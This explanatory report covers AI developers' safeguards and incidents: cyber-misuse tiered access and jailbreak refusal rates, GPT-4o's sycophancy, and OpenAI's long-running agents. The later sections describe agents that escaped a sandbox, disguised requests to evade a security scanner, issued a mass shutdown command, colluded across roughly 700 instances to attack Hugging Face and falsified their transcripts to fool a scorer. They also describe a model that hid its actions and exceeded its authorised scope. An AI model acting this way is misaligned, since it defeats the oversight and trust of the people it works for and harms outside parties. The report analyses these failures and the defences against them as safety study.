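OpenAI designs its safeguards against biological misuse to wear attackers down with refusals, blocks and bans that together become a serious obstacle. The company expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past the safeguards.

The hypothetical developer in the biological safety case allowed itself a month to respond to a new jailbreak, but an attack on software can be much quicker. Astra broke into an operating system in half a day. An attacker can also split the work into harmless-looking requests across several conversations or accounts. OpenAI therefore assesses whole operations as well as single answers, and gives its monitors more context for users it considers high risk. It also has to guard against the model attacking something on its own initiative, even when the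 user has done nothing wrong.

The larger difference is that people with a legitimate purpose in cybersecurity may need the same help as attackers. Anthropic's biological classifiers can block requests from nearly everyone because few people have a legitimate need for that information. In cybersecurity, defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and they may need to build a working attack to prove that it is serious. A hospital's security team can therefore make the same request as a criminal trying to break into the hospital.

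Suppose a filter stops 95% of malicious requests and wrongly stops 5% of legitimate ones, and that one security request in 1,000 is malicious. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 95 malicious ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, so 98% of the requests it stopped would be legitimate. Real filters would probably do worse, because malicious and legitimate requests can have the same wording, and then a filter can't tell them apart from the text alone.

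The Preparedness Framework allows for a different kind of claim, called trust-based access. The developer shows that users who can obtain the dangerous capability won't use it to cause severe harm, rather than showing that users cannot obtain it. The evidence covers who the users are, what they have agreed to, and whether a banned user can return under another name.

### Different models for different users

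OpenAI runs trust-based access through a programme called Daybreak, which began in May 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers it added in August:

- Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general-purpose models without the usual system-level filters on security requests. It is for work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and responding to attacks.
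- Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work and that refuse less. It is for people whose authorised work includes building attacks to test a system.

Applicants for both tiers prove their identity, make legal declarations about how they will use the models, and accept monitoring. Since 1 September, people with individual accounts must also log in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

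The tiers remove different safeguards. OpenAI compared them on advanced requests, such as requests for help combining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests. With Daybreak Blue it completed only 2.0%, because Blue removes the filters around the model but not the model's training to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specially trained model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

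Astra's release followed the same principle. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version will check code for security problems but will not build attacks. OpenAI planned to offer the advanced functions first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts considered high risk than from other public users.

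Anthropic has released one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable and the less restricted Claude Mythos. Its earlier Mythos Preview came with Project Glasswing. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the project as a cybersecurity testing alliance with other companies, including rivals. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic and Google now keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers.

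When one model has two names, a single capability evaluation can cover both, and only the safeguards argument has to differ. A specially trained model like GPT-5.6-Cyber needs its own tests because the extra training may have made it more capable. OpenAI ran such tests and rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, the same level as the model it came from.

OpenAI is also extending access through other companies. It has announced partnerships with 16 large security vendors, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*, and approved partners can build the models into products for their own customers. This could give access to many more defenders than OpenAI could vet itself, but the claim that users are trustworthy then depends on how well each partner checks its customers.

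### Do the safeguards work?

The published evidence is mostly about refusals, and most of it comes from OpenAI. On the company's collection of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with ten tries against Astra would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). But the test covers only the model, and in ordinary use the attacker would also have to get past filters and account bans.

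OpenAI took two precautions to avoid training Astra merely to pass OpenAI's tests. In a fixed set of jailbreaks covering cyber and other risks, half of the prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over a conversation, and counted a success only if Astra resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, which suggests that it learned more than how to resist known jailbreaks.

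None of this tests the claim about trustworthy users. An identity check establishes who someone is, but a security professional can misuse the tools, and a thief can take over an approved account. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model for Astra. The Preparedness Framework suggests two suitable tests, counting how many accounts a red team can create without detection and widening access gradually while watching for abuse. The first is easy enough to repeat often, and outsiders would learn more about Daybreak from a published result than from another refusal rate.

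The burden on defenders is easier to see. OpenAI says its ordinary safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that the filters on OpenAI's commercial models block most cybersecurity prompts, and The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* calls the controls "annoying".

Even approved researchers reported persistent refusals from an earlier specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. In a testimonial that OpenAI published, the chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had needed less than a day for problems that earlier models had failed to solve over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. SpecterOps had early access and OpenAI chose the quotation, but it gives some idea of how much time an unnecessary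 refusal can waste.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safety monitors might also stop work unrelated to security, especially long tasks that an agent carries out alone. A user in ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but if a program connects to the model directly, the task simply stops. The company said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, but it did not estimate how often legitimate tasks would fail, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has struck a good balance.

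### Open-weight models

Tiered access works only while the developer controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers or retrain it to stop refusing requests. No one can check these users' identities or ban them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that a safety case for such a model would therefore need more foresight.

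AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, an open-weight model would match the April results of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and match Astra between January and April 2027. The gap could be wider for the hardest attacks, since a model can match another's test results without having all the abilities the test is meant to measure. But even a one-year gap would be short compared with how long hospitals and power stations keep much of their software in use.

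The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, say publicly what it is doing, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. That last condition requires little if the other model has no effective safeguards, so the decision would depend almost entirely on OpenAI's own judgement of the extra risk.

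Restricting access for a few months is still worthwhile if defenders use the time, because attackers can't exploit a flaw in an organisation that has already fixed it, whichever model they have. AISI mostly advises organisations to take routine steps: installing security updates, controlling access and keeping thorough logs. Those with the fewest staff may find even this difficult. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to Daybreak, and according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, it will prioritise defenders with few resources, including those who protect water and electricity systems, local governments and community banks.

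## Sycophancy in GPT-4o: a failure that no release test measured

Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse are aimed at people who want to do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that could hurt users who had no such intention. The update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, overly sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

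OpenAI published two explanations of the episode. The first, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May and reminded him of the reports engineers write after an outage.

The update did worse than flatter users. OpenAI says that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, repeats Bloomberg's example of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger. The article quotes one that ChatGPT supplied.

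### What each test showed

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release:

- Offline evaluations run a model on fixed sets of questions, with no users involved. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations can block a release. They mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, along with answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The update evidently passed, since OpenAI runs these before it tries a model on the public.
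- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style.
- A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and happy users against a few testers' unease. It released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

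A test for this failure can be simple. A tester could describe a quarrel between two flatmates twice, once as each flatmate, and count how often the model tells both that they are right.

OpenAI was already studying related problems. A post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to research on ChatGPT and emotional well-being, including a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. But OpenAI acknowledges that its work on emotional reliance, in which users come to depend on a chatbot for support, was not yet part of release testing, so the researchers who understood the danger had no test that could stop a launch.

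OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### The likely cause in training

OpenAI first trains a chat model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

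The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery, as an example with invented figures shows. A user asks about a poor business plan. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. Each change moves 20% of the total weight from the main signal to the user ratings. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.66. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.70.

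The A/B test was a poor check on this because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so a model trained to win approval would naturally do well on it. OpenAI also admitted in its first account that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up shows how someone felt about an answer at the time, and they are unlikely to go back and change it if the advice later causes harm.

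OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy disappears, so the cause is plausible but unproven.

### Which safeguards addressed the cause?

OpenAI's responses did different jobs:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Would it have prevented the April release? |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt, then rollback | Stop the harm to current users | No, it came afterwards |
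| Changed training signals | Remove the cause | Possibly, if the diagnosis is right |
| Sycophancy test before release | Detect the failure | Only if a bad result could stop the launch |
| Rule that behaviour problems can block a launch | Act on a warning | Probably, if it covered the testers' unease |

Only the change to the training signals addressed the cause. In its first account, OpenAI said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily and refine its training techniques. Its second account lists six process improvements, all concerning testing, approval or communication. OpenAI did not publish sycophancy scores from before and after a change in training, so outsiders could not tell whether it had removed the cause. Later experiments on reducing sycophancy do report such scores.

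Long-term satisfaction is also an imperfect target, because someone who relies on a chatbot that always agrees with them may be satisfied with it for months. Rewarding that satisfaction could make emotional reliance worse, even if it discouraged the crudest flattery.

The blocking rule most directly addresses the decision that went wrong. OpenAI already tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but it used those tests mainly to track progress. It now promised to treat such problems as reasons to stop a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, the testers' feeling that something was off could have been enough to stop the launch.

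The rule still depends heavily on judgement. OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly. As with cyber risk, the company that wants to release the product also decides whether the warning is serious enough to act on.

OpenAI's later release tests cover more kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company's system cards for GPT-6.2 (the reports it publishes with a model) describe tests of whether models break the principles in its Model Spec. The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy.

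### Why averages and refusal rates miss it

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Steph Batalis (2026) recommends asking of any safety test what it measured and which claims the result supports. OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked the new model, and the result supported the claim that they did. But OpenAI needed to know whether the model was good for them.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people, just as the hospital's chatbot could pass an accuracy test despite its unit errors. If ten of 10,000 test users are in a crisis that the model's answers make worse, their votes barely change the approval rate. They may well click thumbs-up anyway, since the model tells them what they want to hear.

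A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and it helps catch a model that will explain how to make a weapon. But a model should usually respond to a user who wants praise for a bad business plan or encouragement to shout at their boss. Sycophancy is a fault in the content of the response, so a sycophantic model and a candid one could have the same refusal rate.

Many other safety tests have similar limits. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail, ignoring severity. Such a benchmark would count overpraising a poem the same as praising someone's decision to stop eating. The paper also warns against using refusal rates to measure harm to people, because harm may not fall in proportion as scores improve.

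### Anthropic's November 2026 paper

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) makes a broader case for better tests. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. The definition covers users who mean no harm, such as someone asking what dose of a drug to take. OpenAI's blocking tests in 2025 focused on malicious users but included some health questions.

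The paper's main example against using refusal rates to measure safety concerns suicide and self-harm. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model could score well by refusing every question on the subject, yet it would give someone in crisis no support and no directions to human help. Anthropic counts that refusal as a failure. A sycophantic model might fail the same person by agreeing that their situation is hopeless. A good test therefore has to describe what a good answer contains, and Anthropic wants psychologists and other specialists to help write that description.

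Anthropic also objects to tests that end after one question. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems innocent, but together they suggest that the user is looking for vulnerable people to scam.

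To catch this, Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. The whole conversation fails if any answer is inappropriate. This method could also suit sycophancy, because agreement can build up even when the user isn't trying to manipulate the model. For example, someone complains about a colleague, the chatbot agrees, the complaints get angrier, and the chatbot agrees with those too. Graders would have to judge the conversation as a whole, because each reply could look acceptable on its own.

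The paper also separates observational tests, which show how a model behaves, from causal tests, which show whether a particular change altered that behaviour. A company that wanted to prove it had fixed sycophancy would need a causal test. It would train two versions of the model that differed only in the reward signal, then give both the same test. It would also need to report the statistical uncertainty, as Anthropic recommends, because a small improvement might be due to chance.

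Anthropic bases these recommendations on its own experience, and it has an obvious interest in being the one to define a good test. The GPT-4o case is still strong independent evidence for its main point, because OpenAI's many tests gave good results but did not cover the behaviour that went wrong.

### Simulated users and AI graders

Researchers have begun to build tests focused on vulnerable users. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tests AI companions, which are chatbots that play a character such as a friend. One model plays a user and pressures the companion, which is given no information about the test's purpose. The researchers generate 1,300 conversations at each of four lengths: one, three, five and seven turns.

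Failure rates at different conversation lengths need careful comparison, because a longer conversation has more turns in which to fail. If a companion had a constant 2% chance of a harmful reply on each turn, it would fail 2% of one-turn conversations and 13% of seven-turn ones (1 − 0.98⁷). A 13% failure rate at seven turns would therefore not suggest that the model behaves worse as a conversation continues, but a 30% rate would. Both rates matter to users, but they suggest different repairs.

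*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tries to make the simulated user more lifelike by having it write short messages, make typing errors and reveal personal details gradually. Five experts from the project rated its realism without knowing which model was under test. This is a reasonable first check, but the panel was small and internal. *SimAI* (2026) simulates psychologically vulnerable users and tests GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 after a long conversation that the researchers wrote in advance. This can expose failures that a fresh conversation would not.

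The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against online extremism, has tested 11 chatbots with its Elevate benchmark. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, explains in The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* that most earlier work on AI and terrorism examined whether a model would help plan an attack or write propaganda. Elevate covers an earlier stage, when someone brings a chatbot a grievance and their motivation to cause harm is still developing. One of the team's first hypotheses was that sycophancy would make this worse. A chatbot could refuse every request for help with violence and still encourage the anger behind it.

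All these tests require grading thousands of conversations. CompanionSafe uses a language model to do this. Anthropic does much the same in its safety evaluations, where its models grade Claude's answers and people check the grading. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that AI graders may overlook harmful details, prefer longer answers or favour models from their own developer. They may also mark an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if the rest is harmful.

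Using several AI graders does not necessarily solve this. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found that AI safety judges share a blind spot and concluded that audits should not rely on the judges alone. Sycophancy could be especially difficult for AI graders, because if a grader learned from human ratings that people like agreeable answers, it may share the bias of the model it grades. Human experts should therefore check a sample that includes answers the AI graders passed, since checking only the reported failures would not reveal what the graders missed.

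Even a perfect grader would judge only the text, and a simulated user cannot become dependent on a chatbot or make a bad decision because of it. To measure those effects, researchers have to study people over time, as OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had begun to do.

### The case for standard tests

A test written for one company's failure is a poor way to compare companies. If each developer measures sycophancy with its own questions and graders, a customer cannot tell whether one developer's score of 95% is better than another's 90%. A developer could also choose questions that its model answers well.

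Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) scores dozens of models from different developers on a single index. The index combines four public tests with one the company wrote to check whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks. It rewards refusing harmful requests and answering similar harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. A model that refused everything would therefore not come first, which addresses part of Anthropic's objection.

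The index deliberately starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as manipulation, and lists sycophancy for a future version. An update that made a model more sycophantic, as GPT-4o's did in April 2025, could therefore leave its score unchanged. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. That reflects what a determined attacker would face, but some of the difference between two models' scores may come from the filters.

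There is some evidence that imperfect tests can still rank models correctly. *How we measure alignment* describes an OpenAI study in which certain models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests understated the true rate. But the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in use. The study was about obeying warnings, so the result may not hold for sycophancy.

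In April 2025, ranking the GPT-4o update against the version already in use could have shown OpenAI that the update was worse, even without an exact estimate of how often it would flatter people. OpenAI now has a suitable method, which removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them from the same point. Such a comparison could include long conversations with frustrated or lonely users, but the graders would need to know to look for sycophancy.

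Artificial Analysis could also add some sycophancy tests that don't require knowing the right answer. In the flatmates' quarrel, for example, if the model tells each flatmate that the other is to blame, at least one of its answers is wrong.

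## OpenAI's long-running agents: evaluations built from incidents

In 2026, about a year after the sycophancy episode, one of OpenAI's internal models failed in new ways that the company's release tests had not covered. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, then paused access when the model took actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the failures and what the company changed before restoring access.

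### Two failures in long sessions

In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post on GitHub. The model found a real improvement, spent an hour getting past its sandbox, the closed environment OpenAI relied on to block outside access, and posted the result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

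In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised the next one. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that the disguise was meant to get around the scanner.

Short tests can miss such behaviour. Suppose a model breaks a rule at random, on average once in every 1,000 actions. It would break a rule in about 5% of 50-action tests (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), but in more than 99% of 5,000-action sessions. A persistent model may break rules more often, because it keeps looking for a way round obstacles that would have stopped an earlier model.

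### From diagnosis to remedy

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them. It reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer.

Better memory can fix only some of these failures. It doesn't help when a model writes that it is getting around a scanner, because the model hasn't forgotten the scanner. In the contest, the model may have lost track of the instruction to use Slack, or it may have given priority to the contest's instructions, which would resemble a prompt injection without an attacker.

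Many safeguards for AI assistants examine one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. The disguised attempt showed that a model can get past them with a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole session so far for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model has done in long sessions.

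A user who gets many false alarms may start to approve everything, like the office manager with her 80 emails a day. OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

Third, OpenAI concluded that its tests differed from real use in both content and length. It turned the observed failures into new tests and found that a model that improved on them also behaved more safely in use. This is the most important claim in the account, because a model trained against a test built from an incident could easily learn to avoid only that incident. But OpenAI gives no figures to support it. The company also changed the training, monitoring and tests together, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

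### The replay test

To check the monitoring, OpenAI put the model back in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The company says the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and that it judged all the missed ones to be low severity.

OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed, how often the model misbehaved or what share the monitor caught. In a footnote, it warns that the model may not repeat the same action in a rerun, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed setting is imperfect. A rerun in which the model behaves well is no evidence that the monitor can catch misbehaviour.

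A small number of failures would also leave a lot of uncertainty about how often the monitor catches misbehaviour. Suppose the model misbehaved in 12 reruns and the monitor caught 11. A monitor that catches only 70% of misbehaviour would still catch at least 11 of 12 about 8.5% of the time.

The judgement of severity is debatable too. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. A severity rating based on the damage done would understate the risk, because the timeout was luck rather than a safeguard.

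OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. But by the time it published this, other agents at the company had caused a much larger incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises with its permission. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

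OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had assigned by mistake. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack soon took part.

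A monitor that reads a single session could miss much of this, because each agent did only part of the work. Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, again to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Any monitor that relied on those records would have received the same false information as the scorer.

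OpenAI had probably already given the long-running model its new safeguards by then. But it mainly monitored internal use and the largest training runs, not every run in which a model could use tools, so a safeguard that suited a failure well could still be missing where that failure next occurred.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, it began monitoring everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

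### A safety case for a training run

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This moves the safety argument earlier, as Feakins and colleagues had urged. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of a model inside or outside the company.

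The technical part rests on alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI presents these as lists of practices, but they can be arranged as a tree of claims:

- The training run can continue without serious harm to anyone.
  - A. Alignment training: the run does not teach the model to act against its instructions.
    - A1. The tasks and graders do not reward cheating. *Evidence: people and AI agents review the training data, and graders penalise exploits. Failure addressed: agents that try to trick the scorer.*
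    - A2. Tests would reveal a misaligned model. *Evidence: stress tests, and a limit on how far the model recognises that it is under test. Failure addressed: good behaviour that lasts only as long as the test.*
    - A3. The model's written reasoning stays informative. *Evidence: automatic graders never see it, so training does not reward the model for hiding a plan. Failure addressed: misbehaviour that a monitor cannot read.*
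  - B. Containment: a model that misbehaves cannot reach outside systems or alter the record.
    - B1. The sandbox and the systems around it hold. *Evidence: red-teaming with versions of the model from the training run. Failure addressed: escapes.*
    - B2. The record of each agent's actions is accurate. *Evidence: storage that nobody can overwrite. Failure addressed: falsified transcripts.*
  - C. Monitoring: people or software stop misbehaviour before it does serious harm.
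    - C1. The monitor misses few known kinds of misbehaviour. *Evidence: tests on past incidents. Failure addressed: harmless-looking steps with a harmful result.*
    - C2. Somebody responds to an urgent alert in time, or the run pauses automatically. *Evidence: drills and response times. Failure addressed: a warning that nobody acts on.*

The three branches back each other up only if they fail independently. Suppose training has a one in ten chance of producing a model that tries to attack outsiders, containment has a one in 50 chance of failing, and the monitor has a one in 20 chance of missing the escape. If these failures are independent, the chance of an undetected attack is one in 10,000. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor missed half of all successful escapes, the chance would rise to one in 1,000.

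According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines, another member of the team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The dissent resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed, but they wanted an outside team to write it. A colleague knows the system better than an outsider but may find it harder to object. If someone later discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause all the affected runs.

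The guidelines call for researchers to look for the cause of a serious incident by experiment, for instance by changing one part of the training to see whether the misbehaviour disappears. They also call for the findings to be made public. OpenAI reported no such experiment after the sycophancy episode.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that developers did not expect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but would not be a sound safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants OpenAI to treat any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if something prevented it, which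 would include the shutdown command that timed out.

### An alert that did not stop the run

An incident at OpenAI a week before it published the guidelines shows why claim C2 needs separate evidence. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

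The run continued anyway, and its failure to stop automatically left staff confused about whether it should have stopped, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

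OpenAI responded to this failure with a better way to stop a run. In November, it introduced Control Room, a central service that must authorise every request a research job makes to a model. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), Control Room can cut off a job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, without relying on the job's own software. If the service breaks down, no job can get any output. Every research job that uses agents must also be linked to an approved safety case, which gives the safety case a practical function that the Nimrod's "paper safety" never had.

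Control Room cannot detect misbehaviour itself, so it depends on the monitor and on whoever decides to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or said how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the monitor starts with a quick screen of a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer that reads recent reasoning and actions, and then an investigating agent that can reconstruct a whole sequence of events. The quick screen can miss things, so OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5% of what the screen clears. The largest training runs skip the screen and go straight to the reviewer.

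OpenAI tested this system on recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even with September's delay of two and a half hours, staff would have had more than a day to act.

This is better evidence than the earlier replay, because OpenAI gives times and the recording definitely contains the misbehaviour. But the company already knew about the incident when it designed the monitor. A fairer test would use an incident the designers had never seen. The September escape came closer to that, and the monitor detected it.

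### Which safeguard matters at which stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company's reliance on each safeguard changes as a model moves from research to internal use to release. During research, OpenAI does not yet know how well aligned the model is, so it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox.

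Once employees use the model for practical work, it may need access to the wider internet, Slack, company code and internal systems. Strict isolation would make it useless, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system, while continuing to monitor the model. This reliance grows further when the model goes to customers. A model must pass a safety review before entering each new stage.

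The order makes sense, but it means the company gives up its firmest barrier just as many more people start to depend on the model. The evidence for alignment therefore has to be strongest at release, although alignment is harder to test than a network barrier.

Containment is also becoming less reliable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a well-protected simulated network in every run they completed. The older model took a median of 42.6 hours and the newer one 15.4. The models had their safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error made the task easier. In a real laboratory, if a monitor raised an alert within half an hour, staff would still have many hours to stop such an attack.

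### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, in October, but announced in late September that it would not. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also exceeded its authorised scope by going ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

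Each fault makes the other more dangerous, because a user can hardly undo an unauthorised action that the model has hidden.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. This time it had tests for the behaviour, and it cancelled the launch because of a bad result. It hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model, which suggests that it blames the later stages of training for at least some of the problem.

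### AISI's test of unauthorised attacks

The released model, GPT-6 Astra, had a related fault. AISI gave it security tasks in a simulated environment and counted how often it attacked targets outside their scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set of runs.

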